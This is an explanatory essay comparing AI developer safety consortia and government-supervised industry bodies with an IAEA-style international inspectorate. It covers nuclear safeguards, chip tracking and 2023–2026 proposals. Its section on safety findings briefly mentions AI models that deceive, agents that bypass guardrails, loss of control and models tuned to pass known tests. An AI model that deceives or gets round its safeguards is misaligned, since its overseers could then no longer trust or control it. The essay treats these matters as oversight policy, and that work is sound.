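# Public-private safety consortia among AI developers as an alternative to an international agency on the IAEA model

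## What a safety consortium is and what the IAEA does

A safety consortium is a standing body through which competing AI companies share safety findings, set standards or review one another's work, with or without government taking part. People usually weigh it against an international agency with inspectors, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body of states founded in 1957 that inspects nuclear material and advises on nuclear safety. Both ideas concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

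By July 2026 the heads of three such companies had asked for outside oversight, each citing a different institution as a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a US-led international forum and named the IAEA among his models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asked for something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can stop unsafe aircraft from flying.

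Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the disagreement as being about whether government should be the sole final referee. The three institutions also do different work for different members, and they would not cover the same companies. Amodei would decide which companies to cover by the computing power that goes into a model, while Hassabis would use the model's scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks.

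### The four jobs of a consortium

A consortium can share findings among its members, set standards for them, inspect them and punish them, but few bodies do all four. Sharing requires little more than a communication channel and some trust, while setting standards requires agreement on good practice. Inspection requires members to admit outsiders, who may work for a rival, and punishment requires power over members that they cannot escape by resigning. These functions can also conflict, since a company has less reason to report a failure to a body that may fine it for that failure.

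FINRA is at the more powerful end of the range. It writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses securities professionals and monitors the market for manipulation and insider trading (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation. At the less powerful end is the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded in 2023 through which leading AI developers exchange safety information.

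Consortia also differ in how far government takes part. The government can stay out altogether, work alongside the companies as a tester or adviser, or supervise the consortium with power to approve, change or veto what it does. If the government inspects and punishes companies itself, as the FAA does, the arrangement is ordinary regulation rather than a consortium.

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. CAISI evaluates models before release and can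 assess them again afterwards. Developers may provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do without them, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes. CAISI is not itself a consortium, because each company signs a separate agreement with it, but it could do the testing for one.

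### How IAEA safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's system for detecting whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The state declares its nuclear material, and the agency checks the declaration through accounting and inspections. The agency's Board of Governors then judges whether the state has complied, and the case may go to the United Nations Security Council.

The IAEA applies safeguards through agreements with states. Its Statute allows it to safeguard a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes safeguards mandatory for most countries, because states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and must accept comprehensive safeguards to verify that promise. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty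 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) make voluntary offers instead, and the IAEA draws conclusions there only about material in selected facilities. This difference matters for applying the model to AI because the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, are in the group with lighter obligations.

The state then reports its nuclear material and any changes to the stock to the agency, and it supplies design information for a new facility as soon as its authorities decide to build. Inspectors compare the plant's operating records with these reports. They also count fuel assemblies, rods and containers of uranium or plutonium powder, measure samples of them, and compare the results with the declared figures, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. Between visits, tamper-proof seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything.

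For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, within one month. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) applies that goal to Iran's stock.

Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors have routine access only to "strategic points", the places through which the agency expects material to flow, although some of these inspections are unannounced. If the state's explanations do not satisfy the agency, it may carry out a special inspection under a defined procedure. These measures work well for material that the state has declared, but to find secret plants the agency relies on the Additional Protocol, a further legal document that a state may accept. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, the protocol gives inspectors access to every part of the fuel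 cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and to any building on a nuclear site. Inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already at the site for another inspection. They may also collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

Sampling can expose a clandestine programme from even tiny traces because a bomb needs special materials that give off measurable signatures, as Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They doubt that methods based on these signatures can be carried over to software.

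The IAEA's safeguards work follows an annual cycle. According to the agency's *Safeguards explained*, it gathers and evaluates information about a state, designs a safeguards approach for that state, carries out the checks and draws a conclusion about whether the state is meeting its obligations.

When inspectors find non-compliance, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board is a political body. Its outgoing members designate the ten states most advanced in atomic technology. If any of eight regions has no state among the ten, they also designate the most advanced state there. The General Conference, which includes all members, elects 22 more. Each state on the Board has one vote, and most questions other than the budget need only a simple majority. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter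 to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the process as a series of steps, the last three of which (the finding, the call and the report) may come in sequence or all at once.

The agency can impose only modest penalties. It can cut off its assistance, ask for the return of materials it has supplied, and suspend a persistent offender's rights of membership. Anything harsher is up to the Security Council, which may not act. The agency also cannot force its way into a site. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had still not admitted inspectors to the facilities that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) had told its Board in June 2026 that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the declared material there.

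### The IAEA's other role: plant safety

An IAEA inspector on a safeguards visit checks whether the uranium is still there. The agency has far less authority over whether the reactor is safe to run.

The IAEA writes safety standards. There are more than 200, according to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* by Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, in three tiers: fundamental principles, requirements, and guides to meeting the requirements. They apply to the IAEA's own operations and to work it assists. Madsen's *Know the IAEA Safety Standards* describes them as not legally binding elsewhere, with each member state applying them at its own discretion. Many states still copy them into national rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its own safety principles.

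The agency also sends Operational Safety Review Teams, made up of experts, to review how a plant operates. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) class these visits as peer review. The teams visit at a government's invitation. In the early 1990s GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the IAEA had limited ability to choose which reactors its teams reviewed. GAO also reported that some states favoured a binding regime, but that none existed because others, including the United States, held that mandatory compliance would infringe national sovereignty.

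After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states looked for ways to raise safety across borders without giving up that position. Washington (1997) singles out peer review as a notable one. Governments use it under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each party reports on how it has carried out its obligations, and the other parties review the report at a meeting every three years. *Promoting Safety in Nuclear Installations* calls the convention an "incentive instrument", not one that enforces obligations through control and sanction.

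The IAEA places the prime responsibility for safety on the organisation that runs the plant, and treats regulation as a task for national governments. Operators also inspect one another, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators internationally.

### Why "alternative" needs care

Nuclear power has an international inspectorate, national regulators and industry peer review. A safety consortium could do for AI much of what the IAEA does for plant safety, since that work is advisory and industry bodies already do a good deal of it. A consortium would probably be less able to replace safeguards. Safeguards exist because a state may want to cheat, and they depend on inspectors who don't answer to the party they inspect.

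Research on AI governance shows the same division. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might perform and matches them to objectives. For ensuring safe development and use, it gives a "yes" to setting standards and supporting their implementation, but only a "maybe" to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. For managing geopolitical risk, it gives a "no" to the standards work and a "yes" to monitoring and control. It also says an international organisation might monitor compliance in association with industry groups, which would combine the two models.

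*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that writers on international institutions often discuss the IAEA, mostly warning about its limits. Writers on domestic safety regulation look to bodies such as the FAA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hatz describes these writers as quite optimistic. Someone who says that "the nuclear model" has failed or succeeded may have only one of these literatures in mind.

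Advanced AI raises two fears that public statements tend to run together. One is that a government or a company will secretly train a model it has promised not to train. This resembles the diversion of nuclear material, and the natural comparison is an agency with rights of access. The other is that a company with decent intentions will release a model it has tested badly, which is closer to a problem of plant safety. At a summit in February 2026, Altman said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" and stressed the ability to respond rapidly to change, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. The IAEA is an odd model for speed because, although it can send an inspector at short notice, its safety standards pass through specialist committees, comments from member states and a commission before they come into use.

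### What counts as an AI safety finding

Unlike nuclear inspectors, who count material, a safety consortium would deal mainly in information. That information can usefully be divided into safety findings, each of which may be a dangerous capability, a failed safeguard, an incident or a method of testing.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model turns out to be able to do. Amodei's example is his own company's Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at cyber operations he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A failed safeguard is a protection that did not work, such as a refusal that a user talked the model out of. Hassabis wants tests for signs of deception and for attempts by AI agents to bypass their guardrails.

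An incident is an event that has already happened, either in the company's own systems or while people were using its AI. Amodei would require companies to promptly report safety incidents in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. This narrow list leaves out, for instance, a chatbot that gives one person disastrous medical advice.

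The findings should include testing methods, because nobody can report a danger they do not know how to measure. Hassabis suggests refreshing the tests perhaps every quarter, because models come to score so highly on old ones that the results are not very informative. He also wants the standards body eventually to withhold some tests from developers, who might otherwise tune their models to pass. A test therefore loses some of its value when everyone shares it, which is a problem for a body whose first job is sharing.

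One company's finding matters to its rivals because developers train similar systems by similar methods. A capability that appears in one laboratory will probably appear in others soon, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on the rest. A company that hears of a problem early can check its own model before an attacker does. Rivals also share the political consequences. In the summer of 2026, fears about cyberattacks led the US government to intervene over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Axios recounts.

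Disclosing the same information carries risks for the developer. Competitors can learn from a report of a new capability how far a company has got, and others could use a detailed account of a failed safeguard to break it. The reports are also hard to verify because there is no stock of material to check them against. An inspector can audit a state's uranium accounts and find a gap if some has been hidden, but there is no such gap to find when a developer has nothing to declare because it never ran a test.

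## The case for an international agency with inspectors

An AI model can do harm far from the country that produced it. Attackers could use it against any network they can reach, and a disease designed with its help would spread across borders. So a government that regulates its own companies well is still exposed to the mistakes of companies elsewhere. This is why some people want an international agency, and they doubt that companies could solve the problem by making promises to one another. A consortium binds only its members, so a developer in an unwilling country can stay outside. The members also cannot bind their own governments. If a state ordered a company to train a model in secret for its intelligence services, the company would probably comply despite its promises to its competitors.

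Rival governments also need a way to check one another's safety standards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects states to want proof that others are not undercutting theirs. A state that restrains its developers while a rival does not may fall behind, so it has little reason to do so on trust alone. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks there is enough common ground for a minimum standard, since hardly anyone wants AI to escape control or to make biological weapons easy to build. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that if inspectors audited everyone with very large amounts of computing power, each would know that the others were taking basic precautions, and none would have to abandon caution to keep up.

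States founded the IAEA while the United States and the Soviet Union were enlarging their nuclear arsenals. According to SiliconANGLE, Altman cites that history as evidence that rival powers can govern a dangerous technology together.

An agency would also give a say to countries without a frontier developer, which bear some of the risk but would have no seat in a consortium of companies. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that countries must be able to audit AI models themselves instead of depending on a few private firms, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. Belfield's proposed agency would give such countries a further reason to join because, like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology as well as police it.

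### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

The best-known early version came from OpenAI, itself a developer. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human-level systems. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable. They wanted the authority to concentrate on threats to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

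The Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also took up the idea that year, but Belfield notes that nobody offered a detailed plan, which made it easy to criticize.

OpenAI's leaders later gave the agency another purpose. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up, because companies and countries find it hard to escape the pressure of competition. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be a good thing if it could be done, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Both companies were building the systems whose development they hoped someone else might slow. That invites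 suspicion, but it is also what one would expect of firms that each see a danger and would fall behind if they stopped alone.

Altman took a more modest plan to the G7 summit that month. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) quotes his Financial Times article, which proposed "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Government representatives and independent experts would sit on the forum, and Altman hoped it would restrain the commercial pressures that lead to unsafe racing. According to Axios, the forum would certify countries as well as companies and reward compliance with access to frontier models and markets. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters at the summit that the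 forum was for "the different democratic countries" (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026).

Altman names the IAEA as a model, but this forum differs considerably from the authority he proposed in 2023, which could have inspected any sufficiently large project. The forum's main sanction would be to withhold American technology, which would have little effect on a country able to build its own. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the results are enforceable.

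Governments outside the United States went further. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories wanted companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed agreed capability thresholds.

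The call does not mention inspectors or commit anyone to an inspectorate. The countries that matter most were also missing. Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) noted that the United States was then rejecting any push to regulate AI, and Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

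At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that none would face the same dangers alone. According to the UN's own account, carried by allAfrica (2026), he asked states to "begin discussions" and will leave office at the end of December. On 24 November, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

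### Access to chips and data centres

Political calls seldom explain what inspectors would look at. Brundage's answer has two ingredients, which he calls access and credibility.

He uses "access" to mean that the agency could follow part of the supply chain for AI chips and so know where the largest data centres are. Inspectors would visit those sites to check that no chips were missing and nobody was smuggling out a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. They would also audit the AI systems trained or deployed there against safety and security standards. He uses "credibility" to mean that nearly all parties would accept the agency as expert and neutral, which he would secure through rigorous procedures, professional norms and a highly international staff. A consortium could hire equally good engineers, but a foreign government would have less reason to believe them if the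 companies they inspected paid their salaries.

Belfield proposes the agency as one of four institutions in a tiered scheme. National regulators, at the bottom, would scrutinise any training run above a threshold of computing power (he mentions 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure that would rise over time). Developers would notify the regulator before such a run, assess its risks, secure the model against theft and submit it to independent tests. Only companies that accepted this oversight could accumulate enough chips for such a run.

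An International AI Agency would then align the national regimes and monitor whether states and companies kept to the agreed standards. Belfield expects it to grow in stages. Government testing institutes would first evaluate models and share what they learn, and states would turn the best practice into common standards at summits. Monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised, and end with audits of data centres. He would limit inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to a random sample of chips, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

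A Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would back the agency. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The threat has force because these chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a developer cut off from supplies would fall behind within a few years at most. The controls would leave most of the electronics trade unaffected, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that such chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

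The remaining institution Belfield proposes is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would carry out the largest training runs itself, at heavily secured sites. Although it would include both governments and companies, it would not be a safety consortium, because its members would build models together.

Exporters could apply the chip agreement without waiting for the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. But the agreement would constrain some countries more than others. Belfield mentions Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers that might resent the conditions. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, would be one of the states granting or refusing chips. If an American company broke the agency's rules and its own government took its side, it is hard to see who would withhold chips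 from it.

### Whether AI has anything to count

Nuclear safeguards work because inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, and critics have long objected that AI offers nothing comparable. Afina and Lewis, who doubted that software could be detected by its traces, were among those who criticised the analogy in 2023. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. An inspector who compared the stock with the records would therefore find nothing missing.

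Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for its training. Training at the frontier takes huge numbers of scarce chips, in buildings that are visible from outside and use a great deal of power. He cites a forecast that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times the computing power that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The data centre would need tens of millions of chips of the kind then in use and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. He compares training to uranium enrichment because both are long industrial processes that depend on equipment few can make, and outsiders can monitor both before anyone has the dangerous product.

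Chips may even be easier to track than nuclear equipment, because fewer companies make them. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. Brundage notes that there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them, while nine states have nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence because it compares suppliers with customers. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry of who owns the chips.

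An auditor could check such a registry from a distance by sending a chip a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply. A chip moved to another continent would reply slightly late because the signal had further to travel. Another proposal is to send challenges to randomly chosen chips and see which fail to reply in time, since those may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing.

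This seems to me the strongest part of the case, but counting has limits that its supporters admit.

Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on computing power, and he says his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms or training across many sites reduced the need for giant clusters. Brundage thinks an agency could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but that tracking the top hundred would be much harder. Chip counts are also better suited to finding secret training than to preventing a careless release.

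### What the IAEA found and missed

Even where there is material to count, inspectors can count only what they know about. Secret nuclear work in Iraq, Syria and Iran first came to light through means other than routine inspection.

During the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites and reported no diversion, while the government secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. The inspectors uncovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them far wider powers. Their failure to detect it earlier led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. In early 2003 IAEA inspectors with strong powers reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, contradicting several governments, and searches after the invasion found none either.

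In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert that Syria had never declared to the IAEA. Inspectors visited the site the following year, after Syria had cleared it, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its Board of Governors reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) recounts how Iranian whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme. The IAEA then inspected, found Iran in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Wasil concludes that international inspectors provide valuable information but that enforcement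 depends on powerful states, whose positions change. He finds the same weakness in the body that polices chemical weapons, where Russia blocked tougher measures against Syria.

Writing about Iran while it was being bombed, Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, yet the conflict happened anyway. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is harder for inspections to establish than large-scale enrichment. He expects a similar problem with AI, where inspectors might find it very difficult to tell, for example, whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

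Inspectors might also have very little time. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so that diplomats could respond if it began to build one. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. If he is right, periodic visits would come too late, and an agency would need continuous monitoring, perhaps by AI auditors that all sides trusted.

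The nuclear cases suggest that an AI agency would rely heavily on tips. Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales or a worried employee would be more likely to reveal a hidden data centre than a scheduled visit to a declared one. Governments already hold much of that information, but their rivals have reason to distrust it. The agency could investigate leads and report its findings to all of them. This is a more modest role than preventing violations, but an association of companies would struggle to fill it, especially when the suspect is a government.

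### How long an agency would take to build

The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the first use of nuclear weapons. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Belfield dates the model agreement for inspections under the treaty to the early 1970s, which he counts as thirteen years after the agency's founding. The Additional Protocol took another quarter of a century. At the same pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have its model inspection agreement in 2040.

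Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Guterres's one-year deadline is closer to that timetable, but it is for a framework, and states would still have to recruit inspectors and negotiate their access. They would also have to agree on the danger. Wasil notes that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the nuclear threat plain before the IAEA was founded, whereas experts still dispute when and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Belfield hopes that testing will settle some of this dispute by showing what models can do. But he expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades, and he thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could reassure the allies about one another, but not about China, the rival they worry about most.

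Despite the slow pace, work could start on something smaller. In 2023 OpenAI's founders suggested that companies could first voluntarily adopt parts of what an agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then write them into law. Under that plan, the first body to check frontier developers would be one they had agreed to themselves.

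## The case for an industry body supervised by government

A company that joins a consortium voluntarily can also leave it. If a safety test proves slow or embarrassing, the developer can resign and release its model anyway, and its rivals then have less reason to stay. With a supervised self-regulatory organisation, the law makes membership compulsory. The industry still writes the rules, pays the staff and does most of the inspecting, but a supervising government agency has the final say.

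Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argued in April for a government-supervised industry body for AI. His argument starts with the damage that competition does to safety. A developer that tests for longer releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to fund the next model. He cites Anthropic, which gave up a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which cut its testing time before release. If a rule binds every developer, none falls behind by obeying it.

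The other half of the argument is that the government does not know enough to write the rules alone. Much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies, and it goes out of date faster than Congress can legislate. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (July 2026) puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, which an industry-funded body could afford and a government department could not. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory free an ordinary regulator from the usual limits on pay, funding and rulemaking, but says it has never done so, although it has repeatedly given self-regulatory organisations that freedom.

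By the summer of 2026, developers had another reason to want a settled procedure. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that after export controls froze Anthropic's most powerful models, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that when Hassabis published his plan in July, Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, both called it thoughtful.

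### How FINRA and the electricity body work

A brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities, whereas a US company can choose which stock exchange to list on, and so which set of rules to follow. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's governors to be independent of the industry, and the board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

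Minor changes to FINRA's rules apply as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them while the public comments. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. To enforce the rules, FINRA examines firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it for good. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

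The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does similar work for the power grid, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Its history is closer to what AI companies propose, because its standards were once voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, after a utility in Ohio let trees grow into its power lines. Congress authorized mandatory standards in 2005, and utilities that break them can face large fines. The commission reviews those fines and approves NERC's budget.

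The two supervisors have different powers over a body that delays writing rules. The energy commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter, but it cannot write one itself if the proposal is poor. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of any organisation it supervises. Thomas wants an AI supervisor to have both powers. He thinks a self-regulatory body left alone would stop once it had written enough rules to satisfy the law, and would continue only if it expected the government to write the next rule without it.

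### One rule, from proposal to penalty

Thomas gives the example of a rule about biological weapons, and his July article describes how it would be made. The supervisor asks the body for a rule by a deadline set in law. Technical staff draft one, with help from researchers on loan from the companies. The draft would require any model that scores above a certain level on a test of biological risk to go through further tests before release. The board approves the draft and sends it to the supervisor, whose approval makes it binding. If the body misses the deadline or proposes an inadequate rule, the supervisor can impose its own.

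If a developer's new model scores above the level, the developer must submit the results of the further tests. If the results are poor, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Suppose it releases the model without finishing the tests. Enforcement staff, who work separately from the people who design the tests, find the violation and try to agree on a remedy with the developer. If the developer disputes the finding and they cannot settle, the case goes to formal adjudication. The developer can appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

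Under Thomas's April proposal, the body itself could suspend the model and fine the company, with the force of federal law. By July he expected it to impose mostly lighter sanctions, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the supervisor handled suspensions and large fines. The supervisor could also step in when the body failed to act, and punish it for that failure.

Because tests go out of date quickly, under the April article's proposal the body could update its benchmarks at once, and the supervisor would have a period in which to suspend the change. This makes the scheme faster than legislation but also open to abuse. A small change to the threshold score for further tests could exempt a model that a member is about to release, and the supervisor would have to notice the change in time to suspend it.

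### Where the AI proposals differ

Google took up the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his essay on 14 July. Three days later, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan inside the Trump administration (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026).

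| Proposal | Developers covered | Supervisor | Who pays | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Those above set levels of, for example, computing power, revenue or research spending | A new agency | Developers, through fees | A law making membership compulsory |
| Google, June | Those with a model trained on 10²⁶ operations, until a test of capability replaces that figure | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Industry | Annual audits of procedures |
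| Hassabis, July | Those whose models reach set benchmark scores | The federal government | Mostly industry | Voluntary review before release |
| Bessent plan, July | Not reported | SEC | Undecided | Not reported |
| Thomas, July | Those with a model trained on 10²⁶ operations, until a test of capability replaces that figure | An agency built out of CAISI | Providers of computing power | A voluntary body, followed by a law |

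The proposals also differ on what the body would check. Under Google's, each developer would publish a safety framework, and at first outside auditors would assess once a year only whether the developer had followed it. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could correct problems before the report was final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common standards would begin once the FARO had adopted some. Until then, a company could pass by following an undemanding framework. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects more broadly that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

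Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily submit models to the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers became serious enough, a role that Altman and Pachocki had proposed for an international organisation a month earlier.

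He does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for ending the voluntary phase, according to Kahn. In May, while the administration was drafting an earlier order on AI, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, feared that voluntary reviews might become mandatory, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. A voluntary phase can win support from people like Sacks only while its end remains vague, but Bengio objects to that vagueness.

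Less is known about the Bessent plan, which would let financial firms, which feared cyberattacks, help set the standards alongside the AI companies. Bloomberg's sources did not make clear what tests the body would run or exactly what the SEC would do. The SEC has long experience of supervising such bodies, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

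### Thomas's design in detail

Thomas's July article gives the most institutional detail. Membership would be compulsory for any entity maintaining a model trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, a figure he says only a handful of models on the market exceed. The threshold measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, and he regards it as a stopgap that the supervisor would update and eventually replace with a test of capability. He gives this job to the supervisor rather than the members because the threshold determines who pays for compliance and who votes, so established companies would want to set it to suit themselves. The supervisor could also require a company to join if it had plainly arranged its affairs to stay below the threshold.

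Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors, whereas Thomas's April proposal gave each company a seat. Elections make it harder for a single company to push through a rule that hurts only its rivals, and they keep the board from growing with every new member. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

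A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose new governors. Each nominee would need the support of most industry governors and most independent governors, and the supervisor could still veto the choice. Thomas wants governors whom both groups respect. This procedure would probably produce them, but it would also let the industry block an independent candidate it expects to be troublesome. The first independent governors could not be chosen this way, so the law would have to name them or set up a committee to do so.

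Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority too, and with winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Thomas thinks the board doesn't need such eminent members, because the staff would design the tests and the board would approve rules and settle disputes. He wants governors with the skills of an activist investor, who knows how to question managers who don't want scrutiny.

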